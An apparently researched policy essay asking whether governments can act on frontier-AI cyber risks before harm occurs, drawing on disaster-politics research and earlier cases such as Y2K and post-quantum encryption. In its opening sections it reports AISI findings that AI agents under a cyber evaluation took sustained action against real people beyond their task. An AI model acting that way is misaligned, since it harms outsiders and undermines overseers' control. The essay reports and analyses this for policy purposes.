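# Whether governments can act on AI security risks before an incident

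## What counts as acting before an AI security incident?

AI-enabled cyber risk is the risk that an AI model breaks into or damages computer systems, either at a person's direction or by acting without authorisation. The models of most concern are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A government can learn of the danger from a capability warning or from an incident. A capability warning is evidence, available before any harm occurs, that a model could cause serious harm. An incident is an event in which a person or a model harms real systems or people outside a test, or enters real systems without permission. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but was stopped or did no harm. In the first half of 2026, developers, government testers and security agencies issued capability warnings about models that could find and exploit software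 flaws with little human help. Reports of incidents followed in the summer, including several in which AI agents under test had acted against real people or systems.

Six public bodies do much of the testing, warning and supervising. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models and studies how to limit their risks. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of their models, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from the US standards agency NIST that uses the centre's new name. The US National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence and runs a cybersecurity directorate. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security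 Agency (CISA) helps protect critical infrastructure and can order civilian federal agencies to fix flaws in their systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, assesses cyber threats and advises organisations on defence. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

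A vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system that an attacker can use to get in, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of the weakness. NCSC's May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, calls a vulnerability with no security fix a zero-day. Once the vendor issues a fix, or patch, the vulnerability becomes "known", and attackers then have to find systems whose owners have not installed it.

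One example is a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. Anthropic, a US developer, wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on a programme to secure critical software, that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found the flaw and built an exploit for it. An attacker could use the exploit to forge certificates, the digital credentials that browsers use to check who runs a website, and so host a fake bank site that would look genuine to customers. A patch now exists.

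Releasing a patch also creates a risk. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, explains in *Patching and Vulnerability Management* that attackers can deduce the flaw from the patch and then attack machines that haven't been updated. System owners therefore need to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw. NCSC wrote in 2025 that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further.

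Frontier models help both attackers and defenders, though probably not equally. Attackers can use them to search code for weaknesses, write exploits and draft messages that trick staff into giving up passwords. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation of US experts, argues that AI can easily reduce the steps and time these tasks take. Defenders have to monitor systems, check alerts, coordinate several teams and install patches without breaking anything, which is much harder to shorten. Defenders were also at a disadvantage before AI, because they have to cover every system at all times and an attacker needs only one flaw. The National Academies therefore expect attackers to gain more in the near term. They think defenders could gain the advantage over a longer period, since defenders can see inside their own networks and could have AI search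 and repair them continuously.

Defenders have already benefited from Mythos Preview. While testing it, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, which Anthropic says is over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model helped Mozilla find in Firefox 148. Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, and only 75 of these had patches. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Anthropic says such flaws take two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only flaws with a finished patch, so it may understate how long patching takes.

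These are a company's figures about its own product, but security firms, nearly all of them outside Anthropic, examined 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as deserving the rating. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) still found it strange that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and he objected to the company's refusal to release details. Anthropic answers that it was early in the usual 90-day period between discovery and disclosure, and that the people who repair software already had too much to do. NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, was concerned enough about that workload to tell organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates (The Record, *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*).

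A patch protects only those who install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to follow good practice, such as patching quickly. AI tools that help a large technology company may do little for them. NCSC expected the same divide, and saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027.

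### Misuse by people, and agents without authorisation

One kind of AI-enabled cyber risk is misuse, in which a person with hostile intent directs the model. Expert Insights mentions an example in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*: the first AI-developed zero-day campaign, which Google disrupted. A government that worries about misuse will look at who can access a model, whether the model refuses dangerous requests, and how exposed the likely targets are.

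The other kind can arise without a hostile person. An AI agent, a system that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can enter computer systems or act against people without authorisation. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs of a cyber evaluation, agents took sustained action against real people beyond the remit of their task. The institute had given the agents internet access to mirror the tools of a real attacker. AISI calls this one of several such incidents across the sector.

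In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish "bad actors" who use AI for attacks from agents that become the threat themselves. They asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what mattered most. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first in importance, and rules on what agents may do when they interact with outside systems ranked third. Some of the authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services, so the ranking deserves some caution, though the distinction doesn't depend on it.

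The two kinds of risk arise at different times. A criminal normally can't misuse a model until its developer offers it to customers or someone steals it. An agent can do harm months before release, inside the laboratory that built it or at the institute testing it. Keeping a model off the market therefore helps considerably against misuse, but much less against an agent that goes beyond its task during a test.

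### Before what?

People who call for action "before" an incident can mean quite different moments.

The earliest point at which a government can act is before the capability exists. NCSC did this in May 2025 by publishing a forecast that, in the period to 2027, AI would speed up the discovery and exploitation of flaws, and systems without up-to-date defences would fall behind. Such a forecast costs little and gives organisations time to prepare, but its weak point is the timetable. NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely over the same period, though it also warned that technical surprise was likely. A year later, Anthropic cited an AISI finding that Mythos Preview had completed both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulations of multistep attacks, from start to finish. A simulation is easier than a well-defended live network, so the result does not refute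 the forecast, but it suggests that ministers could not safely have relied much on the date.

A government can also act after the capability exists but before the model is released. It usually does this through pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model for dangerous capabilities before the developer releases it. NIST lists a joint pre-deployment exercise by the American and British institutes, then both called AI Safety Institutes. The developer's own staff may have been using the model for some time by this stage, so an evaluation done before any outside misuse can still come after an AI agent has caused trouble inside the company.

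Governments can also act after a model is released but before anyone misuses it. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* is an example. The agency wrote that it had no indications of anyone misusing the new capabilities, and it told organisations how to strengthen their defences in the meantime. But the agency could report only what it could see, and attackers do not announce which tools they use, so a government will rarely know for certain that misuse has not begun. NCSC had judged in 2025 that attackers were almost certainly already using AI of some kind for reconnaissance and vulnerability research.

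The last and loosest meaning is acting before large-scale harm. Misuse may already have happened, perhaps several times, but the damage is still limited. In June 2026 The Record reported that CISA now required federal agencies to sort vulnerabilities by priority, with a deadline of less than three days for some. A rule like this can prevent much harm even if it comes after the first break-ins. But it is weak evidence that a government can act on a warning alone, because officials may already have had real attacks to cite.

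These meanings are easy to confuse. A minister who has had every new model tested before release and one who has made hospitals replace their old software can both claim to have acted early, but neither measure substitutes for the other.

### Lead time and response time

At whatever point a government aims to act, four steps must all succeed for a warning to have any effect. Someone must detect the danger, for instance by testing a model. Someone must judge whether the evidence is sound and the possible harm serious. A person or body with the authority must decide on a measure. Agencies, companies or the owners of computer systems must carry it out.

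The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, similarly divides the task into three capacities that it says the US government needs: situational awareness, policy agility and incident response (CNAS 2025). It thinks the government starts from a weak position, because expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies and the government depends on voluntary arrangements to learn what they know.

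All four steps take time, and the harm does not wait for them. Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the harm it warns of. Response time is the time a government needs to decide on a measure and put it into effect. Early action is possible only if

lead time > response time.

Slow detection and judgement reduce the warning time on the left-hand side, because a test result that nobody has confirmed is not yet a usable warning. Slow decisions and execution add to the response time on the right-hand side. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a measure can arrive in time and still be the wrong one. Response time also differs between measures, so a warning may come early enough for some but not others.

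Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so nobody can withdraw access later. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed on cyber tasks about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. If testers confirm a dangerous capability on the day a company releases a closed model, and the harm comes when anyone can download a model with the same capability, the lead time is roughly four to seven months. That leaves ample time for a patch that takes two weeks to write, provided people install it, but not for a law that takes a year to pass.

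The true figure could be lower, because attackers might steal the closed model or evade its safeguards. The Australian Signals Directorate also warned that cheap open-weight models could reproduce many of Mythos's discoveries, and that the assumption of a lag of many months was "no longer safe", as iTnews reported in *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. The figure could also be higher, because a criminal who can download a capable model still needs time to cause a disaster, and testing the model before release would give an earlier warning.

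When AI agents act without authorisation, there may be no time between the warning and the incident. AISI's agents exceeded their task during the evaluation meant to measure what they could do, so the incident happened before the evaluation could warn of it. In such cases, either the warning has to come from an earlier model or a near miss, or the controls have to be in place before testing starts.

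Before an incident, governments can try to gain time or shorten their response. The National Academies suggest that limits on access to leading models and on exports of critical hardware may "buy time", though they doubt that such limits would be comprehensive or last long. Cybersecurity Dive reported one such limit, the Trump administration's 2026 ban on offering Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to foreign users. Governments can also prepare to respond faster. CISA has held a four-hour exercise in which it and private companies rehearsed their response to a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presented an American plan to add AI failures to existing incident response routines.

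Exercises of this kind mostly speed up what officials do, but much of the delay may come from the organisations that own the vulnerable systems. In a June 2026 statement addressed to those organisations, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) wrote of frontier AI that "The timeline is not years, it is months" (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). They also urged leaders to deal with unsupported legacy systems, a job that many large organisations are unlikely to finish in months.

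## Why do governments usually act after a disaster?

Governments can receive a warning in time and still fail to act. Political scientists have studied why mostly through natural disasters, because floods and storms recur often enough to show what governments spent before and after them and how people then voted. Relief is government spending after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who have lost their crops. Preparedness, which much of the literature also calls prevention, is spending beforehand, such as on levees or firefighter training. From 1985 to 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion a year in damage to American property and crops. The federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

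### Votes for relief and votes for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, collected these figures to find out whether voters give presidents a reason to spend the money this way. They took the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of the 3,141 US counties, and matched them with federal spending records and a database of disaster damage. In simplified form, they estimated

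vote share of president's party = β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share + county effect + year effect.

Damage and spending are measured over the three years before each election, as logarithms of dollars per person. The county effect controls for permanent differences between counties, such as exposure to hurricanes, and the year effect controls for national conditions, such as economic growth. The estimates therefore show whether the president's party did better in a county when it had received more money than usual.

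An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in vote share, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. For preparedness spending, the coefficient was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and even the top of its 95% range was far below the estimate for relief.

Healy and Malhotra then estimated what the unrewarded spending was worth. A 1% increase in preparedness over two election cycles went with about 0.105% less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle and preparedness spending $670 million over two cycles, so each extra dollar avoided about

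(0.00105 × $47 billion) ÷ (0.01 × $670 million) ≈ $7.37

of damage in a single cycle. A levee lasts longer than four years, so they added later savings, with a 4% interest rate and 6% annual depreciation, and arrived at about $15.

Given the standard error on the 0.105, the single-cycle figure could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13, though even the low end is more than the dollar spent. The figure is also an average, and governments presumably fund the most useful projects first, so the next dollar would save less. A US Chamber of Commerce estimate, cited in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), is close at $13, but it counts economic costs and clean-up as well as damage.

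Voters responded to spending over three years about as much as to spending in the last year before the election, so the "myopic" of the title doesn't mean that they forgot the earlier money. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term earned no more votes than the rest, which suggests that confusion about which president to thank wasn't the main problem. Larger projects did no better either. The recipient did matter, since relief paid directly to individuals won votes and relief for communities, such as debris removal, did not. A government that wanted credit for prevention might therefore try paying households to strengthen their roofs. But only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether this would work.

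### Voters who hear about prevention

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters care only about relief. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69% said the government should put prevention first and 20% said relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also favored prevention, and it kept its lead after respondents considered arguments for relief. Before the survey explained the distinction, 30% of respondents mentioned prevention in their own words and 33% mentioned relief.

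The survey also described governors running for re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief, while others had not increased spending. Increasing prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending.

This result can be reconciled with Healy and Malhotra's because the survey told people what the governor had spent. Real voters have to notice it for themselves, and a new levee gets less news coverage than a flood. Gilens and colleagues say that voters favour prevention, at least when it is as visible as relief. They also cite Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief. If so, politicians may do little prevention, publicise even less of it, and then assume that voters who say nothing about it don't care.

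Votes on actual spending partly support the survey. Gilens and colleagues found 11 referendums since 1990 that dealt only with disaster preparedness and that state legislatures had put on general-election ballots. Voters approved nine of them, a slightly higher rate than for legislative referendums in general. The difference is weak evidence, because 11 votes are few and some came soon after a disaster. One of the measures they examined, a California flood-control bond, passed with 64% of the vote in 2006. Healy and Malhotra use the same vote to argue nearly the opposite. Experts had called the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action followed only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that summer. The two readings can both be right, since Californians were willing to pay for flood control but it took a disaster in another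 state to get the question onto the ballot.

Voters seem to pay attention to how officials respond to disasters. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punished incumbents for severe weather damage but reacted far more strongly to what officials did about it. Relief money doesn't always prevent election losses. The federal government sent the Gulf Coast more than $94.8 billion after Katrina, and the president's party still lost heavily in the next two elections, perhaps because voters remembered the botched first days of the response.

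Publicising prevention may help governments get credit for work that voters would otherwise not notice, and one case suggests that it can. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million under Project Impact, a programme that involved local businesses and community leaders in disaster planning. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the change in vote share for the Democrats, who held the White House, was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra warn that other differences between the counties could explain this.

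### Why a sensible voter might punish prevention

Informing voters may not be enough if they distrust the people spending the money. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a formal model in which voters don't know politicians' motives. The voters are fully rational and certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for voters. They still re-elect those incumbents at very high rates, and would punish one who spent more.

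An example with invented numbers, much simpler than the model, shows how this can happen. Suppose 80% of politicians are honest and pay for a flood barrier only when it is needed, which is 10% of the time. The other 20% always want to build one, because a friend owns the construction company. Voters can't judge whether the barrier is needed. If they see a politician start to build one, the probability that he is honest falls from 80% to

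(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 29%.

An honest politician who expects voters to suspect dishonesty will hesitate to build even a flood barrier that the town needs. Once honest politicians stop building, only dishonest ones still build, and the voters' suspicion becomes justified. Flood relief suffers less from this problem because everyone can see the flood.

A small laboratory experiment gives similar evidence. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes how Talbot Andrews and her collaborators put thirty students into groups of five and gave them real money to prevent simulated disasters. Each group's leader knew what prevention cost and could exaggerate it to the others. When leaders stood to gain from exaggerating, the others trusted them less and contributed less. Thirty students are weak evidence about a national electorate, but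 the experiment isolates the motive that the model depends on.

On this account, voters should be less distrustful when a leader has no way to profit. Andrews suggests committing funds to stated uses in advance, and mentions an Oklahoma mayor who raised money for disaster prevention with few details and embezzled $4 million. It should also help if an independent body confirms that a measure is needed, since voters then don't have to judge the need by the politician's character. Stating the price plainly may also matter because, according to *Preferences for Prevention* (2023), people tend to assume that expensive problems have expensive solutions.

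### The preparedness paradox

Suppose the honest politician builds the barrier anyway and it works. The town stays dry, and residents can't easily tell whether it would have flooded without the barrier. This is known as the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention removes the evidence that it was necessary. Critics can then call the money wasted, and the next government may cut it. In February 2001, the George W. Bush administration cancelled Project Impact on the same day that an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where the programme was later credited with limiting the damage.

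In *Shocks and Politics*, Bussell (2025) describes how hard preparation is to see, even when you look for it. She arrived in Maputo, the capital of Mozambique, during a tropical storm to study disaster preparedness. The streets were flooded and the drains were full of rubbish, so the city looked badly unprepared. She later learned that officials had been tracking the storm and preparing for evacuations, and had already stocked inland areas with boats.

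She argues that experience weakens the paradox. People who have lived through an earlier disaster can compare the damage then with the damage now to judge what the preparations achieved. When a severe cyclone approached the Indian state of Odisha in 2013, officials easily evacuated people days ahead of the storm from areas that a similar cyclone had hit in 1999. People elsewhere in its path were much more reluctant, and officials had to force some to leave.

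Bussell uses this to predict when governments have an incentive to prepare, and she tests the prediction in ten African and three South Asian countries. She predicts that leaders have the strongest incentive when many people remember a past disaster and a strong opposition could exploit a second one. They still have a fair incentive when people remember a disaster but the opposition is weak, because a mishandled disaster can cause unrest. They have little incentive if few people remember one, even when the opposition is strong. If she is right, governments have little reason to prepare for a hazard that nobody has yet experienced, though people might learn something from a near miss or a disaster abroad.

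### Who pays and who benefits

Voters aren't the only influence on prevention, because many preventive measures impose costs on somebody who can object. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule costs five firms $2 million each and saves a million households $20 each. The households gain $20 million and the firms lose $10 million, so the rule is worth having. But each firm has good reason to hire a lobbyist, while hardly any household will write a letter about $20. The imbalance is greater when the benefit lies in the future, because the firms know the rule will cost them money but the eventual victims don't yet know they will be harmed without it.

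A disaster makes the victims identifiable and gives them a shared grievance. Governments can then send relief directly to them, and Healy and Malhotra found that voters reward this kind of spending.

The argument concerns who organises more than what people want. Gilens and colleagues cite political psychology research finding that self-interest seldom dominates people's views on policy, which may explain why their respondents supported prevention despite its diffuse benefits. Someone still has to organise that support. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson thought that rules with concentrated costs and diffuse benefits usually needed a skilled advocate to speak for the unorganised majority. Opposition weakens when the government compensates the firms that would bear the costs, or when another industry that would lose money in a disaster, such as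 insurance, lobbies for the rules.

Governments can have a similar motive to leave the cost to others. Bussell cites an argument by Cohen and Werker (2008) that local and national leaders prepare less when they expect a higher authority or foreign donors to rescue them. Making relief money conditional on earlier preparation would weaken this motive, but only if donors were willing to refuse help to a flooded town that had not prepared.

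### What disasters change, and what they leave alone

A disaster should make it easier for governments to act. In *After Disaster*, Birkland studies earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events, which are sudden, harmful events that make citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem and often press for solutions. The public learns of such an event at about the same time as officials do, so officials lose their usual control over when to discuss the subject.

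The theory predicts a rise in attention, but whether new policy follows depends on who is ready to use the event to push for it. According to a student's summary of the book on MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland found that earthquake politics centred on reducing future damage and hurricane politics on relief, and he attributed the difference to a broader and more cohesive coalition of people working on earthquakes. According to a second student summary, he also analysed testimony to Congress and found that groups that want change use an event to mobilise, while groups in power have to play it down or defend existing policy.

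The broader evidence suggests that most disasters lead to little policy change. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) compared 85 countries over eight years in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*. Countries with more frequent or more severe disasters were generally no more likely to improve their policies for reducing disaster risk, after allowing for income, the type of hazard and the initial quality of their policies. Healy and Malhotra similarly found that US counties did not receive significantly more preparedness money after suffering more damage. These averages can hide a few exceptional cases, such as Hurricane Katrina, after which Congress reorganised FEMA and provided $3.6 billion for levees and other flood control.

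Public attention faded even after Hurricane Katrina. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters put hurricane protection first. The questions differed somewhat, and some repairs had presumably been made by then, but the drop is still large. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government had begun a larger programme of flood protection for the city, due to finish in 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina hit. A government can guard against this by having a proposal ready before a disaster and securing funding for the full duration of the work.

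Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offer a more general account in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Politicians can attend to only a few subjects at once, so they leave most policy to specialists who share a view of the subject and keep control over it. Policy then hardly changes for years, even as evidence against it accumulates. Eventually outsiders redefine the subject or take it to a different institution, such as a court. The resulting attention brings in new participants, who attract more attention, and policy can change a great deal in a short time. Baumgartner and Jones call this pattern punctuated equilibrium.

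The theory can be tested against budget data. If governments adjusted smoothly to new information, annual changes in their budgets would roughly follow a bell curve. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Jones and Baumgartner found that US budgets had many more tiny and huge changes than a bell curve would have, and fewer medium-sized ones.

A focusing event can trigger such a burst, but punctuated equilibrium doesn't require one. A change in how people see a subject can be enough, so in principle a government can act decisively before any harm. The theory describes the pattern of change over decades, but officials can't use it to predict whether this year's warning will lead to decisive action. It does imply that governments adjust more gradually where fewer bodies can block a change, and a fixed date for reviewing a policy would put the subject back on the agenda even when nobody is paying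 attention.

### The gap between warning and response

Scholars of war and intelligence instead ask why leaders fail to act on warnings they have received, a problem they call the warning-response gap. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) examined what American officials knew before the Japanese attack of December 1941. The officials had decrypted Japanese diplomatic messages and had other signs that war was approaching. But the useful clues, which she called signals, were mixed with far more misleading or irrelevant information, which she called noise. The signals became easy to distinguish from the noise only after the attack.

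Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that in famous intelligence failures, the leaders who received the information made the worst mistakes more often than the people who collected or analysed it. Better collection won't help much if leaders dismiss the warnings they receive. Betts also doubted that any reform could remove the problem, because a system that reacts to every ambiguous sign will produce many false alarms.

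Some arithmetic shows how many. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any year. A warning system raises the alarm before 90% of disasters, and also in 5% of the years when nothing happens. The probability that a given alarm is genuine is

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%.

Acting on the alarm is still worthwhile if it would prevent the disaster entirely and the loss would be more than about six and a half times the cost of responding. But a minister who responds to every alarm will find that about 85% of them are false, and her colleagues will soon stop listening. Her record will look even worse than it is, because some of the disasters she prevents will also look like false alarms (the preparedness paradox).

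In *Warning about War* (2019), Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto treat a warning about conflict as an attempt to persuade. They argue that hindsight makes past warnings seem clearer than they were, and that a leader's response depends partly on who gives the warning, how they put it and whether the leader is ready to hear it. A minister may be less likely to act on an accurate report from an analyst they have never met than on a vaguer one from a trusted adviser. Governments should therefore be more likely to act early when the people warning them have a good record, have direct access to decision-makers and recommend something specific. Cheap, reversible first steps also help, because they make a false alarm easier to forgive.

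### Conditions for early action

Bussell treats motivated leaders and a capable state as necessary conditions for thorough preparation. The other theories mostly identify circumstances that make early action more or less likely, and nobody appears to have tested them all together. Jointly they predict that a government will be most likely to act before harm occurs when:

- voters can see the preparations and know whom to credit for them;
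- many people remember a similar disaster, or can compare their own situation with that of a less prepared place;
- leaders fear that a badly handled disaster could cost them power;
- leaders cannot profit from the spending, and someone independent confirms the need for it;
- a cohesive group of experts or likely victims can match the influence of those who would pay;
- a worked-out proposal already exists, and few bodies can block it;
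- the warning comes from a source that leaders trust, and the first measures cost little if it proves wrong;
- public agencies have the staff and authority to carry out the plan, and keep their funding after attention fades.

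## Which earlier technology risks were met in advance?

Governments have sometimes dealt with a technological risk before it did serious harm. The clearest example is the year 2000 date fault. Two partial examples are the US military's reorganisation after a 1997 exercise and the replacement of encryption that quantum computers may one day break. The main response to the Morris worm of 1988, the WannaCry attack of 2017 and the Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021 came after the harm. Britain planned for a pandemic well in advance, but for the wrong disease. The cases differ in what the warning was, who was responsible for the problem, how long action took, what it cost and whether it averted harm.

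### The year 2000 date fault

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. Small errors appeared years before 2000. *Modernising Government in Action* (2000), the UK Government's account of the British effort to fix the problem, reports that in 1996 a computer rejected a batch of tinned corned beef because it calculated that the tins were 96 years out of date.

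Some British departments began work on the millennium bug in 1995. Ministers began directing the work centrally in late 1997, when they set up a cabinet committee and a company called Action 2000 to lead the national campaign. Each department remained responsible for its own systems, and together they had to check more than 300,000 critical ones. Independent assessors examined 25 sectors of the national infrastructure, and Action 2000 published the results as traffic-light colours. In March 1998, over a quarter of businesses had done nothing to prepare. By October 1999, 86% of small and medium-sized firms had finished or were on course to finish. Central government spent about £380 million on its own systems and £16 million on public information, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard's *Millennium bug*.

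In the United States, Senator Robert Bennett put the Y2K fault on the Senate's agenda in 1996, and in February 1998 President Clinton created a council to coordinate the work. The country spent an estimated $100 billion, or about $365 per citizen, according to Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999). The federal government paid $8.5 billion of that. John Koskinen, who chaired the council, put the worldwide total at $200 billion (Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999)).

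Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about why. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged the spending on preparation necessary in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The economist Quiggin argued in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that most of it was wasted, pointing to countries that had done much less. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, yet Italy had no serious trouble. Many small firms around the world repaired faults as they appeared, an approach known as "fix on failure".

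Quiggin also thought officials could have seen this coming. Gartner, a consultancy, expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% later that year. On that basis, there should have been about (10 + 55) ÷ 35 ≈ 1.9 times as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. Nobody had reported a critical system failing in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was also zero. The weakness of this argument is that many organisations had repaired their systems by 1999, which would have prevented some early failures too. Quiggin's partial answer is that some organisations were poorly prepared when they entered the 2000 financial year.

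The Senate committee had other explanations for the calm abroad. Countries that started late could copy the methods of those that had started early, and many organisations simply turned their clocks back. Countries also failed to report problems. Thirty-two of them, including Britain, told an international monitoring centre that they had had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported some. Quiggin replies that if late, cheap repairs were good enough for Italy, Australia should have waited as well. That is a fair point about Australia, but late starters could copy methods only because other countries had started early.

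Heavy Y2K spending in 1998 was reasonable given the evidence available, but some of the checking in late 1999 probably wasn't. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of the chips embedded in equipment would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 found a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In his later article *Y2K*, Quiggin accepted that the repairs were a success in large organisations whose critical systems relied on correct dates, but he objected to work such as checking microwave ovens. A reader who had written laboratory software replied that his team had found faults that would have affected pathology services used by millions of patients. No government seriously evaluated the work afterwards, so it is unknown how much of the money went to systems like the pathology software and how much to checks like those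 on microwave ovens. According to Computerworld's *Congress* (2000), a congressional panel concluded that the federal money was well spent but did not investigate whether any of it had been wasted.

Governments usually underspend on prevention, so a case of possible overspending needs explaining. Quiggin attributes it to managers avoiding blame. A manager who recommended waiting would have been blamed for any failure, and might have been sued in America, while one who overspent could credit the programme when nothing happened. The date strengthened the incentive to spend, since everyone knew when the failures would come and whom to ask about them.

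### Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

Much of the encryption that protects internet traffic relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them quickly. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a machine, but a spy agency can store encrypted messages today and read them once it has one.

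Another mathematician, Michele Mosca, expressed the urgency as an inequality. There is a problem if

time the data must stay secret + time needed to change the encryption > time until the quantum computer.

Suppose medical records must stay secret for 15 years and a hospital needs 10 years to replace its encryption. A quantum computer that can break the old encryption would come too soon if it arrived in 20 years, because records the hospital sends under that encryption in year nine must stay secret until year 24.

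In 2016 the US standards agency NIST asked cryptographers for "post-quantum" algorithms, which run on ordinary computers but are meant to resist attacks by quantum ones. Researchers then spent years attacking each other's proposals. In 2022 two of them broke SIKE, a candidate that had survived several rounds of NIST's review, in about an hour on a single processor core. A government that rushed to choose a standard might have adopted SIKE. NIST published its first three finished standards in August 2024.

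The standards agency had a clear job, but every organisation has to replace its own encryption. A 2022 presidential memorandum set 2035 as the target for the US government, and the White House later estimated the cost to federal agencies at $7.1 billion over ten years. In June 2026 an executive order directed federal systems to move to the new standards on specific timelines and called for procurement changes that would also affect suppliers, the National Law Review reported. The order came almost ten years after NIST's call, when most of the encryption still had to be replaced. Whether this averted harm depends on when the quantum computer arrives and how much encrypted traffic spies have already stored.

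### An exercise against the Pentagon's own networks

By 1996 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had warned for three years in a row that the military's computer networks were open to attack, but the Pentagon had not created a joint command to defend them.

In June 1997 the US military ran an exercise called Eligible Receiver. A team from the NSA played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba, using equipment and tools that anyone could obtain. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) describes how the team showed it could compromise civilian infrastructure, then broke into military networks and seriously degraded commanders' ability to give orders. One of the team's leaders said they had used only about 30% of what they had. The team entered the National Military Command Center on the first day, according to SC Media's *Book ‘Dark Territory’ chronicles how NSA hacked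 DoD command-control systems*.

The exercise also showed that nobody was clearly in charge. A Marine general who observed it noted that it was hard to tell a crime from a directed attack, and therefore hard to decide whether the police or the military should respond. In December 1998 the Pentagon created a joint task force to defend its networks. The task force became fully operational in June 1999, two years after the exercise. Rivalry between the services caused some of the delay. The National Security Archive (2019) found that the Navy had objected to the task force's automatic authority over the systems of units under attack, and to a draft that gave both top posts to the Air Force.

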